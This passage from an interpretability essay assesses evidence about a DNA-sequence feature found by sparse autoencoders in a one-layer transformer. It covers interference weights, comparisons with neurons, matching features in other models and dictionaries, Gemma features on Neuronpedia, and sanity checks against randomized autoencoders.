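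This resemblance supports the interference explanation but doesn't prove it. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because that gave a better match, and they ask readers to treat all their claims with low confidence. They also needed a more complicated toy model to reproduce the base64 feature. That feature's useful weights overlap in size with the interference, so discarding the small weights doesn't separate the two. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) applied a method for ranking weights to this more complicated model. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights brought the loss below that of the full model, which suggests that some of the discarded weights were harmful.

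### Evidence from a trained language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the MLP's output from its input. They then wrote out every virtual weight between the model's tokens, positions, features and logits, turning 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

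They scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight w from a feature to a token's logit, it is

½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the feature's activation and p is the probability of the token. A large weight scores close to zero if the token is never plausible when the feature is on. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when the researchers remove the weight. In the invented DNA example, removing the weight for AGT costs 2.8 when AGT comes next but saves about 0.17 when anything else does. The weight is therefore helpful only if AGT follows more than about 6% of the time.

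The clearest example of interference involves the token "IN", as in ACETYLCHOLINE. Its largest direct weight is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. It is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from the same token. Ranking the weights by effectiveness drops "utions" and moves "E", the correct ending, up to second place.

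The results varied by feature. One feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the Chinese period and pieces of Chinese characters. These weights were helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness instead of size barely changed the list. Another feature fired mainly on the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights were on Arabic-script tokens. Those weights were ineffective or harmful, so anyone who relied on the top tokens would have misunderstood what the feature does.

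Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (natural-log units), compared with a total loss of 3.38. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

A/1/2937 looks much more like the Chinese feature than the French one. Its top tokens match the text it fires on, and their weights are clearly separated from those of the rest of the vocabulary. These tokens should also score well on effectiveness, because AGT and GCC are plausible continuations exactly when the feature is strongly active. The 5'-TCT ablation gives some direct evidence of this, but it tests all of the feature's weights at once, so it can't show that each one helps.

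Nobody has reported the effectiveness or helpfulness of this feature's individual weights. The two models also differ in ways that could affect the amount of interference. The 2023 model has a residual stream half as wide, which leaves less room for features, but it trained on about a thousand times more text. Measuring helpfulness would take fairly little computation, because Turner and colleagues give an exact formula for weights that go straight to the logits. Until someone does this, only the group of nucleotide tokens at the top of the list deserves much trust. An unrelated token with a moderately high weight would more likely be interference than a sign of what the model associates with DNA.

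## Comparison with neurons and with other models

Some of the model's 512 neurons respond to a single kind of input. Dictionary learning would have achieved little here if A/1/2937 were just a copy of one of them, so Bricken and colleagues looked for a DNA neuron in two ways.

"Towards Monosemanticity" searched for a neuron similar to the DNA feature by comparing activations and by comparing weights. Across a large sample of text, the neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature's is A/neurons/67, but DNA makes up only a tiny fraction of the text that activates it. In the weight comparison, the feature's direction has one coefficient for each neuron, and the largest belongs to A/neurons/227, which has no DNA among its top examples.

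The researchers trust the correlation more than the coefficients. In earlier experiments, the correlation occasionally turned up a neuron that resembled the feature when the coefficients did not, perhaps because neurons fire on different scales. As an invented example, suppose one neuron reaches 10 on many kinds of text, while another fires only on DNA and never exceeds 0.5. The feature's direction might have a coefficient of 0.4 for the first neuron and 0.05 for the second. Ranking by coefficient would pick the first neuron, but correlation ignores scale, so it would find the second.

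The text of "Towards Monosemanticity" doesn't give the correlation between A/neurons/67 and the DNA feature. For the base64 and Hebrew features, the most strongly correlated neurons have correlations of only 0.18 and 0.1.

### Directions spread over many neurons

A feature that doesn't match any single neuron could still be a simple combination of two or three. The study's text doesn't break down the DNA feature's direction by neuron, but it does so for the Arabic script feature, in which 27 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude. Every direction has length one, so a direction matching a single neuron would have one coefficient of 1 and 511 zeros, while one spread evenly across all 512 neurons would have coefficients of about 0.04 in magnitude.

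The Arabic feature's three largest coefficients are negative. A ReLU neuron can't output a negative number, so these coefficients mean that the neurons fire less when Arabic script is present than the rest of the reconstruction would predict. Looking only at what makes a neuron fire would miss this. When Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script, they found one neuron with one such example.

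Neel Nanda measured how features were spread across neurons for a whole dictionary in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023). Nanda's model also had one layer, but it had 2,048 neurons, used a different activation function (GELU) and was trained on web text and Python code. For each feature, Nanda squared the coefficients and calculated what share of the total came from the largest one and from the next nine. About 4% of features were mostly one neuron, another 4% were mostly a small group, and 92% were dense, meaning that the top ten neurons together accounted for less than 35% of the total.

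That cutoff is generous, since the top ten coefficients of a random direction in 2,048 dimensions would account for only about 5%. Nanda also found that the coefficients were much more uneven than in random directions, so individual neurons still matter to some extent. He couldn't rule out that the autoencoder adds noise and that the true features involve fewer neurons. Still, a DNA feature without a matching neuron would be normal for this method.

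### Are features easier to understand than neurons?

In the 2023 study's blind scoring, features had a median score of 12 out of 14 and neurons a median of 0. The rater judged examples from the whole range of activation strengths, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic in their strongest examples. The rater formed an interpretation, then gave points for confidence in it, how well the activating and promoted tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. A score of 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

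Some of this gap probably arises because features fire less often than neurons, which leaves fewer firings to explain. In random text samples used for the automated scoring, features were off on an average of 88% of tokens and neurons on 54%.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives more recent evidence that sparsity matters. It used GPT-4o-mini to describe 100 neurons and then to predict, from each description, which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was 0.565 for an ordinary transformer, 0.667 for a model with 32 times as many neurons, and 0.866 when only a few of those neurons could be active at once.

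Bricken's team had less success with sparse neurons. They trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time and found that the neurons could still be polysemantic. The two results are compatible, because a neuron can be predictable from a short description without being perfectly monosemantic. But they suggest that a sparse autoencoder gets some of its advantage over neurons from being sparse.

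### The matching feature in a second model

The researchers looked for a counterpart to the DNA feature in transformer B by calculating the feature's correlation with every feature in B/1, a dictionary for that model, over about 41 million tokens. Feature directions can't be compared across the two models because neuron 67 in one doesn't correspond to neuron 67 in the other.

The best match for A/1/2937 in the other model is B/1/3680, with a correlation of 0.92. Its top output tokens are also pieces of DNA such as AGT, and in both models these tokens form a group separate from the rest of the vocabulary. The correlation between the two features is higher than the 0.8 between A/1/2937 and the yes/no DNA proxy. This may be because both features fire on spaced triplets that the proxy rejects, or because two features that vary in strength can match each other better than either matches a yes/no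 signal.

The DNA feature matches its counterpart more closely than is typical. The median correlation between a feature in A/1 and its closest counterpart in B/1 is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Features had an advantage because each had 4,096 possible matches, while each neuron had only 512. Half the features have no counterpart with a correlation above 0.72, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that the two dictionaries may have divided some contexts differently, or that the models may have learned different things.

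Later studies found that autoencoders trained on the same language model can learn different features when only their random seeds differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Smaller models and smaller dictionaries shared more, so A/1's features were more likely to recur with a new seed than those of Llama's dictionaries. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) distinguishes strong universality, in which two dictionaries contain the same features, from weak universality, in which the features differ but the relationships among them are similar. B/1/3680 is evidence of strong universality for one feature.

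*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often individual features recurred across 96 autoencoders trained on the same GPT-2 activations. Most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to surface patterns, such as particular strings of letters.

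The match in B/1 is evidence that the DNA feature is stable across runs, which one might not have expected because DNA is rare and recognizable from its letters. But this is only one trial, and a feature that reappeared in half of all runs would have a 50% chance of passing it.

Bricken and colleagues call the comparison between A and B "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for", because the two models have the same design and training text. It can't show whether a model with a different tokenizer, more layers or less biomedical text would learn the same feature. For base64, the researchers also cite a similar neuron in an earlier Anthropic model with a different activation function, but they mention no such precedent for DNA.

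### Would a larger dictionary split the feature?

A/1/2937 is the only feature devoted to DNA in the 4,096-feature dictionary A/1. Larger dictionaries often replace one feature with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. In the study's clearest example, the 512-feature dictionary A/0 has one base64 feature, A/1 has three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary A/2 has many more.

The three base64 features in A/1 make distinctions that the researchers hadn't expected:

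- A/1/2357 fires mainly on letters.
- A/1/2364 fires mainly on digits. It promotes nearly the same tokens as the letter feature, but it gives digits much less support. The tokenizer explains why: it would have merged two neighboring digits into one token, so a single digit is a sign that the next token is not a digit.
- A/1/1544 fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. One clue was its strong response to ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces.

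The DNA feature could split in similar ways. A larger dictionary might separate short primers from long sequences, or DNA in spaced triplets from unbroken strings. The tokenizer could also affect the split, because a short token such as A would rarely come just before letters it would have merged with. Bricken's team trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on the same model but didn't report in the text how many of those features respond to DNA. Finding only one DNA feature in A/1 therefore doesn't show that the model represents DNA in only one way.

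A general DNA feature might survive in larger dictionaries alongside narrower ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders of increasing size on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in their roughly 4,000-feature dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. In some cases a broad feature disappeared at a middle size and came back in a larger dictionary, next to its narrower versions. This makes it plausible that A/1/2937 would persist, but embedding models are very different from a one-layer transformer, and searching A's larger dictionaries would test this much better.

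### DNA features in Gemma models

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing autoencoder features, lists several apparent DNA features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They are weak evidence that the 2023 feature generalizes, because language models wrote most of the labels and the labels don't always agree. For one feature in the 27-billion-parameter model, one label describes DNA and RNA sequences and another describes the notation for mutations, which a model could easily represent separately.

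The tokens that these features promote don't show whether the labels are right either. The top tokens for a feature that Neuronpedia labels "DNA sequences" in the 9-billion-parameter model include digits and fragments of unrelated words. Neuronpedia's label for another feature in the 27-billion-parameter model describes strings of A, T, C and G, but that feature's top tokens include "nintendo" and "tinder". These lists don't prove the labels wrong, because top tokens can be misleading in a deep model.

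It is less clear that a feature in the 2-billion-parameter model represents DNA. Neuronpedia labels it "DNA sequences", but A, T and AAT are among the tokens it suppresses most, the opposite of what A/1/2937 does. The feature comes from near the end of the network, where the tokens a feature most promotes or suppresses are usually a better guide to what it represents. It also fires on 0.427% of tokens, 20 to 40 times as often as the three larger models' features above, so much of the text it responds to may not be DNA.

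Neuronpedia has similar entries for the newer Gemma 3. It labels one feature "DNA sequences" but shows its firing rate as 0.000%. Another, labeled "DNA", promotes the words "DNA" and "oligonucleotide", so it probably concerns the topic rather than the sequences themselves. None of these pages includes a test like the 2023 proxy or the 5'-TCT ablation.

### Does the feature belong to the model or to the text?

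B/1/3680 comes from a model trained on the same text, so it can't show whether the DNA feature reflects something the model learned or just a pattern in the text. The shuffled-weights control is more useful here because it keeps the text the same but shuffles the model's weights. Any interpretable features that remain probably depend little on training.

The shuffled model had a higher median automated score than the trained model because of its single-token features. Bricken and colleagues counted a feature as single-token if the same token was the most active one in all 20 of its strongest examples. Among the remaining features, the trained model scored higher, and the shuffled model's scores resembled those of polysemantic neurons. A/1/2937 fires on many different tokens, so it belongs to the group in which the trained model scored higher. Claude did no better than chance at judging which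 tokens the shuffled model's features promote.

A model with shuffled weights might also have a feature for DNA. Attention with random weights still mixes information from earlier tokens, and DNA passages repeat a small set of tokens that rarely appear elsewhere. That mixture could be distinctive enough for an autoencoder to find. Some of the shuffled model's features did fire on parts of recognizable contexts such as code, but the study's text doesn't report whether any fired on DNA.

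Heap and colleagues cite the 2023 study as evidence that automated scores can distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones. The shuffled model's higher median contradicts this, at least for the raw scores. In Heap and colleagues' own experiments on larger models, trained and random versions often scored about the same. But when they counted the distinct tokens that activated each feature, they found that features from trained models responded to a wider variety, especially in later layers. They limit their conclusion to average scores and do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from training.

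In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues instead used trained language models and restricted what the autoencoder could learn. One version had fixed random directions, and another had a fixed random encoder, which largely determined when its features fired. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

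The restricted autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on interpretability, and scored 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained ones. The causal editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.

The soft-frozen version produced the near-tie on causal editing. In the same setting, fixed random directions scored about 0.55 and the fixed random encoder about 0.64. The soft-frozen version is only partly random, because its encoder can freely learn when each feature fires. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful vector at right angles to the random one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Across all the model layers tested, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better at causal editing in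 20 of 30 comparisons.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, unlike the DNA feature, which is rare.

These studies make average scores weaker evidence, but they don't show that any particular feature is random. A/1/2937 has more specific evidence in its favor, since it promotes nucleotide tokens and removing it made the model worse at predicting the DNA after 5'-. The ablation would be stronger evidence with a control, because subtracting any large vector from the MLP could harm predictions. Subtracting a random vector of the same size at the same tokens would show how much of the harm is specific to the DNA feature. A second control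 would be to train a partly random autoencoder on transformer A and run the same tests on its best DNA feature.
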